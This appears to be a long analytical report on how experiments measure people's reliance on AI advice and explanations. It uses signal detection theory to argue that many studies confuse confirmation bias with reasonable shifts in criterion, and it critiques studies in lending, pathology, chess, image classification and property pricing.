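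| | Accepts right outputs (H) | Accepts wrong outputs (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System agrees | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| System disagrees | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

She accepts 70% of the wrong outputs that agree with her and only 30% of the wrong outputs that don't. Careless reading of the charts that support her view would lower her d′, which measures her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but her d′ is almost the same in both rows. Agreement has instead moved her criterion by about 1, so she accepts more outputs, both right and wrong, when the system agrees with her.

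If the experimenter had pooled the two rows, she would have accepted 81% of all right outputs and 42% of all wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.08. This is higher than the d′ for either row, because right outputs agree with her first judgement more often than wrong ones do, and she accepts outputs more readily when they agree with her. The pooled d′ therefore partly reflects her own judgement, and the experimenter might wrongly credit the chart for what she already knew about borrowers.

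Having few cases also makes d′ unreliable. If an officer accepts all six wrong outputs that agree with her, F is 100% and z(F) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. But if the officer accepts all 62 agreeing outputs without reading any charts, the correction gives her an H of 56.5/57 and an F of 6.5/7, and so a d′ of 0.91, although her true discrimination is zero. An experimenter needs many more than six wrong agreeing outputs before trusting a d′ for agreeing cases.

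Berger and colleagues apply the same measures to people who disagree with the advice. On average, these people accepted correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people discriminated weakly between correct and incorrect advice and were reluctant to accept either. Four of the datasets included explanations, but Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern linking explanations to either measure.

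In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. In one analysis, participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. If most advice is right, people who become more willing to follow all of it will score better without having learned to recognise a bad answer. The study gives no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, though it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

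### Why a shift in the criterion is not yet bias

Even an unbiased officer should shift her criterion when the system agrees with her, so a shift alone isn't enough to show confirmation bias. The system is right in 56 of the 62 cases where it agrees with her but only 24 of the 38 where it disagrees, so she should need a stronger reason to reject its output when it agrees.

Signal detection theory also gives the size of the shift she should make. If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equally costly, the criterion that produces the most correct judgements is

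c = −ln(odds that the output is right) / d′,

where the odds are those before she reads the chart. With a d′ of 0.77, the best criterion is −2.9 when the system agrees (odds of 56 to 6) and −0.7 when it disagrees (24 to 14). These are 2.2 apart, about twice the shift that the officer made. She was too strict in both situations, and reacted to agreement less than she should have.

With a criterion of −2.9, the best possible officer would accept more than 99% of the wrong outputs that agreed with her. The chart is so uninformative that it is almost never worth overruling a conclusion that she and the system reached independently. An experimenter who looked only at how many of these errors she accepted would call her biased, even though she was following the best available policy.

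The best criteria also depend on the costs of the two mistakes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the optimal criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff. If accepting a wrong output costs the bank four times as much as rejecting a right one, the officer's best criteria become −1.1 and 1.1. They are still 2.2 apart because the costs move both by the same amount. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that people who receive alerts from a detection system do best with two criteria, one for when the system raises an alert and another for when it doesn't.

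The best criterion also depends on whether the person or the system is more accurate. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while the system was right 87% of the time. They would have done better just by accepting more advice. In another dataset, people classified book reviews as positive or negative and were right 88% of the time, slightly more often than the system. Their criterion was already close to neutral, and they needed better discrimination.

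The officer may also have good reason to treat one verdict more strictly than the other. A prediction of something rare is often wrong even if the system is fairly accurate. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening, where about 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it will test positive, so only about 7% of the positive results are right. Overlooking how rare the condition is is called base-rate neglect. If few applicants default, the officer will usually guess repayment, and most predictions of default will differ from her guess. She should be wary of these predictions because defaults are rare, but the experimenter may think she distrusts them because they disagree with her.

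Von Felten and colleagues studied how this neglect interacts with a flawed system. They asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with a system's advice. Each participant used two systems, with 60 patients per system. One system had learned from equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other mostly from dengue cases, a problem known as class imbalance. The experimenters chose the patients so that each system was right exactly half the time.

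With the balanced system, the average RAIR was 55% and the average RSR was 58%. With the unbalanced one, RAIR fell to 12% and RSR rose to 75%, so participants had become much less willing to switch. They also seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, since the two ratios add up to 113% for the balanced system but only 87% for the unbalanced one. This second conclusion is less certain because participants had three diseases to choose from, and some may have switched to an answer that the system hadn't suggested.

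Some of this reluctance may have been reasonable. The experimenters had told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, but it was far more common among the patients in the experiment. A participant who believed what she had been told would have rejected correct predictions of dengue, which would have lowered her RAIR.

The same experiment raises a problem for any measure that starts from a user's first judgement. As participants worked through the cases with the unbalanced system, they began to choose dengue more often even before they saw its advice. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the system had amplified the participants' base-rate neglect. Whatever the cause, participants' first judgements on later cases were no longer independent of the system, so agreement between the two was weaker evidence that either was right.

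### What researchers measure, and what questionnaires miss

Researchers have not settled on one way to score reliance. For their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases and narrowed 729 results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. They found three views of what appropriate reliance means.

Ten of the experiments used the "traditional view," which compares the user's final decision with the advice. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance, whatever the user thought at first. By this standard, the officer who never changes her answer over-relies on 6 of the system's 20 wrong outputs, even though the system never influenced her.

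Another ten took the appropriateness view, which uses RAIR and RSR and so avoids this error by leaving out the agreeing cases. The remaining two took the dominance view, which is about whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or detrimental. It classifies all eight combinations of a right or wrong first judgement, right or wrong advice, and right or wrong final decision, so it counts shared errors as "detrimental reliance". But that label assumes the system played some part in the officer keeping her wrong answer, and her decision alone can't show whether it did.

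"Over-reliance" is also calculated in different ways. The selective officer follows 10 of the 20 wrong outputs, so on the traditional view her over-reliance is 50%. Another measure uses the right answers she gives up when the system contradicts them, which are 4 of 14, or 29%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those four cases by all 38 disagreements, which gives 11%. Readers need to know the denominator before comparing an over-reliance figure in an abstract with any other.

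Twenty of the 22 experiments also collected subjective measures, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. Raees and Papangelis argue that these measures show how users perceive a system but not whether they rely on it appropriately. A single rating at the end of the session also can't show whether a user trusted outputs too much when they agreed with her and too little when they didn't.

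Such ratings also do not predict behaviour very well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' ratings of their trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The correlation with how often they used the AI's explanation in their decisions was only 0.26. Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow advice would not measure whether they follow it when it is right. It would rate the officer who always switches above the one who switches selectively, although the selective officer makes fewer mistakes.

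## How common experiments overstate trust in explanations

In a common kind of experiment, participants see an AI system's outputs with explanations and rate how much they trust the outputs. The experimenter compares their ratings with those of a group that saw only the outputs, and reports the difference as the effect of the explanations. But that difference also depends on how often the outputs matched what participants already believed, which the experimenter largely determines by choosing the system and the cases.

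### How the choice of cases changes the result

Suppose a chart raises a loan officer's trust by one point on a seven-point scale when the system's output matches her first judgement, and has no effect when it doesn't. The chart's average effect across the experiment, in points, then equals the proportion of cases in which the two match.

If the officers and the system are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 82% of cases (both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%), so the experimenter will measure an effect of 0.82 points. If the officers are right 70% of the time and the system 80%, as in the 100 applications from the last section, the effect will be 0.62 points. If the experimenter picks cases so that the system disagrees with the officers 70% of the time, the effect will be 0.30 points.

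Explanations can also lower trust. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes cases, including one in insurance fraud, where users questioned accurate predictions because the explanation clashed with what they knew. The last column of the table assumes that the chart also subtracts one point when the system disagrees.

| Cases in the experiment | Agreement | Effect if the chart adds a point under agreement | Effect if it also removes a point under disagreement |
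|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI both right 90% of the time | 82% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Users right 70% of the time, AI 80% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| AI right 50% of the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| AI chosen to disagree in 70% of cases | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The officers react to the chart in the same way in every row, but going by the last column, one experimenter would report that explanations increase trust, another that they have no effect, and a third that they reduce it. Each average is correct for the cases in that experiment, but it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the explanation.

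Experiments with an accurate system and a familiar task will tend to produce the largest effects, because users and the system will usually agree. But users have the most to gain from a second opinion when it differs from their own, and in the 0.82 experiment the chart adds no trust in those cases.

Comparing right outputs with wrong ones doesn't solve the problem, because the officer agrees with right outputs more often. This difference in agreement also inflated the pooled d′ in the last section. When the officer and the AI are both 90% accurate, the chart raises her trust in right outputs by an average of 0.9 points and in wrong ones by 0.1, even though she reacts only to whether the output matches her own answer.

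An experimenter who recorded participants' first judgement of each case, before showing the output, could report the two effects separately. In the first three columns of every row, the effect would be one point under agreement and zero under disagreement. Asking participants afterwards what they had first thought is a poor substitute, because the output may already have changed their minds. Even separate figures would not show how much of the one point was bias, since a matching chart can be evidence that an output is right.

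### When prior knowledge is enough to pass the test

Some experimenters ask participants to predict the system's output instead of rating their trust, on the theory that people who can predict a system understand it. But if the system is usually right, a participant can do well by ignoring the explanation and giving the answer she believes herself. If there are two possible answers, and she and the system are each independently right 90% of the time, she would predict 82% of the outputs this way.

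In their 2021 study, González and colleagues dealt with this by including a model that people could not predict from their own knowledge. All the models were versions of BERT, an early language model, and had to pick out the words in a Wikipedia passage that answered a question. The strong model was right on about 75% of the questions. The rule-following model had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared, so it was right on only about 15%. A medium model scored about 20 points below the strong one on a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

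The study compared two methods of choosing which words to highlight. The first, called gradients, scores a word by how much the model's output would change if the word's numerical representation changed slightly. The second, integrated gradients, adds up such scores along a path from a reference input to the real one.

In the first task, 123 participants guessed which words the strong or the rule-following model had picked. Each participant answered 35 questions and saw the model's actual choice after each guess. Some saw highlights from one of the two methods and others saw none. In the second task, 48 participants saw highlights from two models side by side for 30 questions each and chose the model they thought would perform better. The table shows the proportion of correct responses.

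| Task | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the strong model | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Predict the rule-following model | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Pick the strong model over the rule-following one | – | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Pick the strong model over the medium one | – | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An experimenter who tested only the strong model would have preferred integrated gradients. But with the rule-following model, gradients outperformed integrated gradients by a statistically significant 0.11. In the second task, participants could use either method to tell the strong model from one that followed an absurd rule. When the weaker model also behaved more or less sensibly, however, participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance.

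The reversal is less certain than it appears from these numbers. In the second task, the difference between 0.95 and 0.89 was not significant, so integrated gradients had no clear lead. In the first task, González and colleagues left out each participant's first 15 questions after noticing that accuracy rose at about that point. With all the questions included, gradients led for both models, by 0.82 to 0.71 for the strong one and 0.64 to 0.34 for the rule-following one. The choice of model still matters, because the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.30, but the ranking stays the same. González and colleagues suggest that participants needed more practice to learn from integrated gradients.

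Participants without highlights had only their own knowledge to rely on. For the rule-following model, they gave the true answer to 48% of the questions and the model's answer to only 16%, although they saw the model's choice after every question. González and colleagues attribute this to belief bias. Expecting the true answer is sensible when a model is usually right, but these participants had plenty of evidence that this one wasn't. González and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may also have had little incentive to look for the pattern.

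The result was similar for passages with added sentences that tend to fool models but not people. On these passages, participants who saw gradient highlights for the strong model gave the true answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time, so they seem to have relied partly on their own reading.

Neither task shows which method describes the models more accurately. In the harder comparison of the second task, about half of participants' comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, against about 15% for gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients is the more faithful method. If it is, the words that seemed irrelevant did influence the model, and an engineer looking for faults could use the highlights that participants dismissed.

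Participants' pay may make these problems worse. González and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on prior beliefs when they are short of time, and point out that crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee, earn more per hour if they hurry. Their own participants received $5.25 for about 20 minutes' work, a decent wage that still rewards speed. If participants hurry past the highlights, researchers may credit the explanation for trust that came from agreement alone.

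### Judging one output at a time

Experimenters usually show participants one output and one explanation, and ask whether the output is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared this task with one in which participants had to choose among several outputs. They ran 19 studies of image classifiers, with 50 participants each.

The studies tested four kinds of visual explanation. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps of the image regions that contributed to an output. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image with small patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons into a series of yes-or-no steps. Some studies used photographs of birds, which the system had to identify by species, and others used ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals.

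In Kim and colleagues' agreement task, participants saw one output with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the output was right. "Agreement" here means that the participant accepts the output, not that the output matches the participant's first judgement, which the researchers did not record. The table's first two results columns come from the study, and the last two come from applying the previous section's signal detection formulas to those averages.

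| Images and explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

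Participants accepted about 60% of the wrong outputs on average. They could hardly tell right outputs from wrong ones, and in every study they leaned towards accepting.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the name doesn't fit well because confirmation bias requires a prior belief. Participants in these studies were not bird experts, and the experimenters hid the species names so that nobody could use what they knew about birds. A participant who sees a heat map for an unnamed species has no opinion about whether the bird belongs to that species, so the studies found a lenient criterion rather than confirmation bias.

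The participants may have had other beliefs, such as that AI systems are usually right. Accepting most outputs would then be reasonable, even if the experiment contained more errors than they expected. For GradCAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well the heat map picked out the object. This is evidence against a simple version of a reason match, in which participants had a view about where a good system should look and accepted heat maps that covered the bird and not the branch.

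The studies also can't show that explanations caused people to accept the outputs, because they didn't include the necessary comparison. Kim and colleagues say they left out a group without explanations because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no relevant information. But they could have given another group heat maps made for different images. If that group had also accepted about 60% of the wrong outputs, the explanations' content would not have been responsible.

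In the main task, participants saw four possible outputs for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. They couldn't do well by accepting every explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the system's own output was right, participants who saw GradCAM heat maps for birds chose correctly 71.2% of the time. The figures were 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree.

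GradCAM therefore looks much more useful here than in the agreement task, where it barely helped participants tell right outputs from wrong ones. But when the system's output was wrong, participants using GradCAM found the right species only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which of the four outputs the system had chosen, they were correct 69.2% of the time when the system was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The heat maps seem to have shown them which species the system had chosen, which helped them identify the bird only when that choice was right.

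Participants still valued the explanations, so an experimenter who asked only for their opinions would have reported a success. They would switch to a system without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores.

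### Comparing an explanation with no explanation

When participants trust a system more with an explanation than without one, they may be responding to the explanation's content or just to being given one. Bove and colleagues write that an explanation raises trust regardless of its quality, and cite two experiments from 2019. In one, a small study of a nutrition app, empty explanations, which researchers call placebic, raised trust about as much as real ones did.

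Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, set out to show that experiments without a placebic group are misleading. They recruited crowd workers to solve chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. The third got explanations that taught something they could use again, for example that a pawn move would attack the king and rook at once. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help.

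The results don't support the abstract's claim that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the assistant, and if anything the group without explanations was the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the interface annoyed people, because most of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared.

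Performance did depend on the explanations. On the final puzzles, participants given useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a scale that rewarded speed and few mistakes. Those given empty explanations averaged 0.102, and those given none averaged 0.110. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. An experimenter who left out the group given empty explanations would have found no clear benefit, and one who relied on the survey would have concluded that the content of an explanation makes no difference.

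These results are tentative, because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at the final puzzles as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. Motivation had already been a problem in the pilot study, where participants earned a bonus for each puzzle solved without error and stopped trying after their first mistake. The researchers then cut the penalty for each mistake to a fifth of a puzzle's reward, but many of the discarded attempts were still incomplete or solved by brute force.

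An uninformative explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's output with real explanations, with no explanations, or with a map that marked visually striking areas but revealed nothing about the classifier. People predicted less accurately with the map than with no explanations. Comparing the real explanations only with the map would have exaggerated their benefit, so such experiments also need a group without explanations.

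The same experiments also limited how much prior knowledge could help. One task used pictures of huskies and wolves, which most people can tell apart unaided, so the experimenters made sure the classifier was wrong on half of the examples. Someone who always guessed the true animal would correctly predict the classifier's output only half the time.

### Researchers who judge explanations by their own reasons

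Researchers can bring their prior beliefs into an experiment before any participant arrives, when they decide which explanations look good enough to test. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) noticed themselves doing this while preparing highlighted passages for *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a study of a question-answering system. They thought highly of a method when it marked the words they would have marked themselves, and were disappointed and frustrated when it didn't.

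In "explanation confirmation bias," an evaluator compares an explanation with the one she expected and takes a match as a sign of quality. This match, called "reason match" in this report, is little evidence that the explanation is faithful.

A similar preference may have affected the materials. Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people to highlight the words that explained their own answers, and they marked about 15 words on average. The machine methods spread their scores over the whole passage and overlapped with the human highlights by only about a fifth. Pafla and colleagues showed participants only the 15 highest-scoring words from each method, partly in the hope of making the machine highlights more "human-like". The highlights became easier to read, but participants were judging an edited version of the methods' output.

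In the main study, 136 people each judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients. But those who saw the human highlights judged 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for those who saw integrated gradients and 79% for those who saw none. These differences were not significant, and Pafla and colleagues say that their study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. Still, the highlights that participants rated as more helpful did not lead to more accurate judgments in this study.

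Pafla and colleagues suspect that participants preferred highlights that matched the words they expected. The study doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't record which words each participant would have chosen. Participants rated highlights that only marked the system's answer in the passage about as highly as those made by people, so they may just have liked being shown where to look.

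The study also illustrates how the mix of right and wrong answers affects the apparent value of trust. Participants who trusted the system more tended to make worse judgements (correlation −0.38). Across all conditions, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, greater suspicion could prevent many mistakes while causing few. If 95% of the answers had been right, the same suspicion might have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

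### Evaluations since 2025

Some recent evaluations have adopted these controls, though usually not all of them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which compares versions of the Shapley method behind SHAP, has each participant review cases with and without explanations in an otherwise identical interface. It measures both accuracy and confidence to detect explanations that raise trust without improving decisions. Its analysis accounts for the model's errors and the participant's experience. To identify confirmation bias, it would also have to account for whether the participant already agreed with the output.

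Users' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. Participants gave two of the methods similar ratings for ease and understanding, although their accuracy with the two differed by about 20%. More confident participants were also more accurate with one method but not with another, so validating confidence ratings on one method does not show that they are reliable for others.

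Palod and colleagues reduced the role of prior knowledge by using problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruiting people who could follow the explanations but not check the answers. Such people are less likely to have a confident first judgement that the system's answer could match. This choice makes sense for studying users who depend on a system's own explanations, but the results may not carry over to a loan officer who has an opinion on every application.

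Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed prior knowledge almost completely. They showed 200 participants meaningless curves and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The answer depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, but other stretches looked much the same, so participants needed a highlight to find the right one. Depending on the group, the highlights overlapped with the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, but they otherwise looked alike.

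Participants with perfect highlights correctly predicted 69% of the classifications, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 62.5% with 85% overlap, but the experimenters could not tell whether this drop was real. In the two lowest groups, it was 54.4% and 52.5%. Even with perfect highlights, only 14 of 51 participants could say what pattern the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights, so ratings from people with faulty explanations were not useful as a warning.

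Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, but good and bad highlights looked identical, so their content fairly clearly caused the difference. The flat fee of £3 may still have encouraged participants to hurry. The experimenters had estimated that the task would take 20 minutes, which would have paid £9 an hour, but half the participants finished in about 12 minutes or less and so earned more than £14 an hour.

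Because nobody has beliefs about meaningless curves, participants could not do well by assuming the AI would agree with them. For the same reason, the design can't measure confirmation bias. To measure it, an experimenter has to use a subject on which participants already have opinions, and record those opinions before showing them the system's answer.

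## What studies have found about prior beliefs and AI explanations

Several research teams have shown people an AI system's output on a case they already had an opinion about, and measured whether agreement between the output and that opinion affected trust, confidence or decisions. They usually found that people favoured outputs that matched their opinion. An unbiased user would favour them too, so the results show bias only if the preference was stronger than users' own knowledge could justify.

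### Professionals who see their judgement confirmed

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and a mock AI system's assessments and triage recommendations. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their own initial diagnoses. Police officers in *Just like I thought* also followed recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement, and adding explanations did not affect their trust.

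Bashkirova and Krpan call this preference for matching advice confirmation bias, but the preference alone is not enough to show bias. Participants who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted them. That would be reasonable if they were more accurate, but people can claim expertise without being accurate.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias in a task with numerical answers. They asked 28 specialists, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again, this time with an AI model's estimate displayed. The display also showed the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the model had classified with the highest confidence, and participants could turn on coloured dots marking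 every cell it had detected.

The researchers studied false confirmation, where a wrong AI output supports a person's wrong first judgement. They selected cases in which a participant's first and final estimates were both off by more than 5 percentage points, and calculated how strongly the final estimate depended on the participant's first estimate and on the AI's estimate.

| AI's estimate | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI's estimate | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
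|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of her own, and wrong in the same direction (78 cases) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points from her own (139 cases) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias, because participants gave its advice more weight when it was close to their own view. But the way they selected cases could have produced some of this difference. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first says 60%, and the AI says 42%. If she follows the AI and answers 44%, she is within 5 points of the true figure, so the case drops out of the analysis. If she ignores it and answers 58%, the case stays in. The second row of the table therefore omits cases where participants followed distant advice that was right, which makes distant advice look less influential than it was. This can't happen in the first row, where any answer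 between two wrong estimates is also wrong.

A second measure in the study can make participants seem to favour advice close to their first estimate even when they ignore all advice. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by that distance plus the distance between the final estimate and the AI's, so a participant scores 0 if she keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. The average was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Suppose a pathologist pays no attention to the AI, but her second estimate differs from her first by 10 points, up or down, because two weeks have passed. If her first estimate was 50% and the AI says 55%, she will score 0.53 on average. If the AI says 80%, she will score 0.27. To measure how much estimates shift without advice, the researchers would have needed a group that judged the images twice without the AI.

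Even with a perfect measure, it would still be unclear what an unbiased pathologist would do. An estimate far from her own is some evidence that the model misread the image, so she should give it less weight. When the AI's estimate is close to hers, she can't know that both are wrong in the same direction, so it is reasonable for her to become more confident, although in these cases that confidence does harm.

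Participants judged half the images with a ten-second countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues expected to increase confirmation bias. Instead, participants relied more on the AI in general. The further the AI's estimate was from a participant's own, the further their final answer tended to be from the AI's, but the countdown weakened this link slightly, from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers interpret this as less confirmation bias. But giving all advice more weight also weakens the link, because final answers end up closer to the advice whether or not people favour advice that agrees with them.

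Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke of physicians who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. These errors are a serious problem for patients, but their share of the total is a poor measure of bias, because if the physicians had settled every disagreement with the AI correctly, all their remaining errors would have been ones the AI shared.

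### When a chart contains the user's own reasons

Every participant in the pathology study saw an explanation with the AI's estimate, so the results can't show what the explanation added. The employment agency experiment by Wan and colleagues can show this because only some of the counsellors saw feature weights. It ran in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors in all six saw the algorithm's rating of each jobseeker's risk as low, medium or high, and those in three also saw the six features that contributed most to the rating. Each counsellor then made a final assessment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

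Wan and colleagues inferred which features counsellors thought important by finding the seven, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy, that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments. They then counted how many of the seven were among the algorithm's top six. The averages below follow from their regression results.

| Features in common | Confidence without weights | Confidence with weights | Difference |
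|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

The two differences are 0.28 points apart, which is the increase in relative confidence that Wan and colleagues reported. But nearly all of that increase comes from counsellors losing confidence when nothing matched. Counsellors who saw a matching chart were hardly more confident than those who saw no chart.

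A counsellor who sees six reasons and considers none of them important may be right to have doubts, and Wan and colleagues did not check whether the assessments turned out to be correct. The effect also depends heavily on the cases with no shared features. When the researchers added cases with one shared feature, the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.08.

The counsellors' beliefs are uncertain too, because the researchers inferred them from decisions the counsellors made after seeing the algorithm's assessment. If the charts persuaded counsellors that age mattered, the researchers would have counted that as a prior belief.

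Wan and colleagues also assigned whole job centres to each condition. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that shuffled the centres could not produce a p-value below 0.05. They shuffled individual cases instead and reported p-values below 0.01, which probably overstates how certain the result is. But they point out that the effect was larger when they compared cases further apart in overlap, which a simple difference between the centres would not explain.

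### Explanations that strengthen what people already believe

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied what people learn about the world from AI explanations, rather than how much they trust the system. In their first experiment, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. Each investor could keep ten units of money or lend them to a borrower. The investor ended with twenty units if the borrower chose to repay and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

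Investors saw ten characteristics of each borrower, such as agreeableness, patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then judged the original ten borrowers again without help. One group also saw LIME feature weights alongside the predictions. No investor learned how any investment turned out, so feedback could not have caused changes between the first and last stages.

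At first, investors paid most attention to agreeableness, which the charts showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it 45% less weight while the charts were on the screen, but returned to their original weighting afterwards. They were also somewhat wary of competitive borrowers at first and tended to trust patient ones, and the charts supported both views. In the last stage, investors who had seen the charts gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start, and patience 59% more, relative to those who had seen only predictions. Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how investors weighted the characteristics.

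Bauer and colleagues suggest that people readily absorb explanations that confirm their beliefs and forget those that contradict them. But the study had only one strongly contradicted belief, so the result could have other causes. For example, a long bar may be easier to remember than a missing one. A low weight also doesn't prove that agreeableness is uninformative, because the algorithm may get the same information from a related characteristic.

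The experiment gives clearer evidence of a different error, double-counting information. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77% of the time, almost as often as the others (80%). But when the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, investors who saw charts overruled it 47% of the time, compared with 21% for those who saw only the prediction. The AI had already taken competitiveness into account, so an investor who overruled it for that reason was counting it twice. In the final stage, investors who had seen charts made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the others.

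The charts changed how participants judged borrowers, but a questionnaire about trust might not have detected this, because the two groups expected the AI to be about equally accurate (72% with charts and 71% without).

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 property professionals, with an average of almost 14 years in the industry, to estimate asking prices per square metre for German apartments. The apartments differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. Participants used sliders to show how many euros they thought each attribute added to or took off the price, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then priced eight other apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP weights. Afterwards, they set the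 sliders again.

Participants who had no help changed their beliefs by an average of €166, which shows how much people's answers vary anyway. Those who saw only predictions changed theirs by €165, and those who also saw explanations changed theirs by €299.

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the attribute moving the price in the same direction. They estimated how strongly experts' later beliefs depended on the explanations they had seen. Explanations had a weight of 0.30 when they conflicted with an expert's earlier belief and 0.47 when they confirmed it. For beliefs held with high confidence (4 or 5), the weights were 0.15 for conflicting explanations and 0.45 for confirming ones. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The estimates come from 708 judgements, twelve from each of 59 people.

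### Would an unbiased expert have done the same?

According to Bauer and colleagues, someone who followed probability theory would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it confirmed her belief. This is true if her uncertainty and the system's errors both follow bell curves of known width, but not if the system is sometimes simply wrong.

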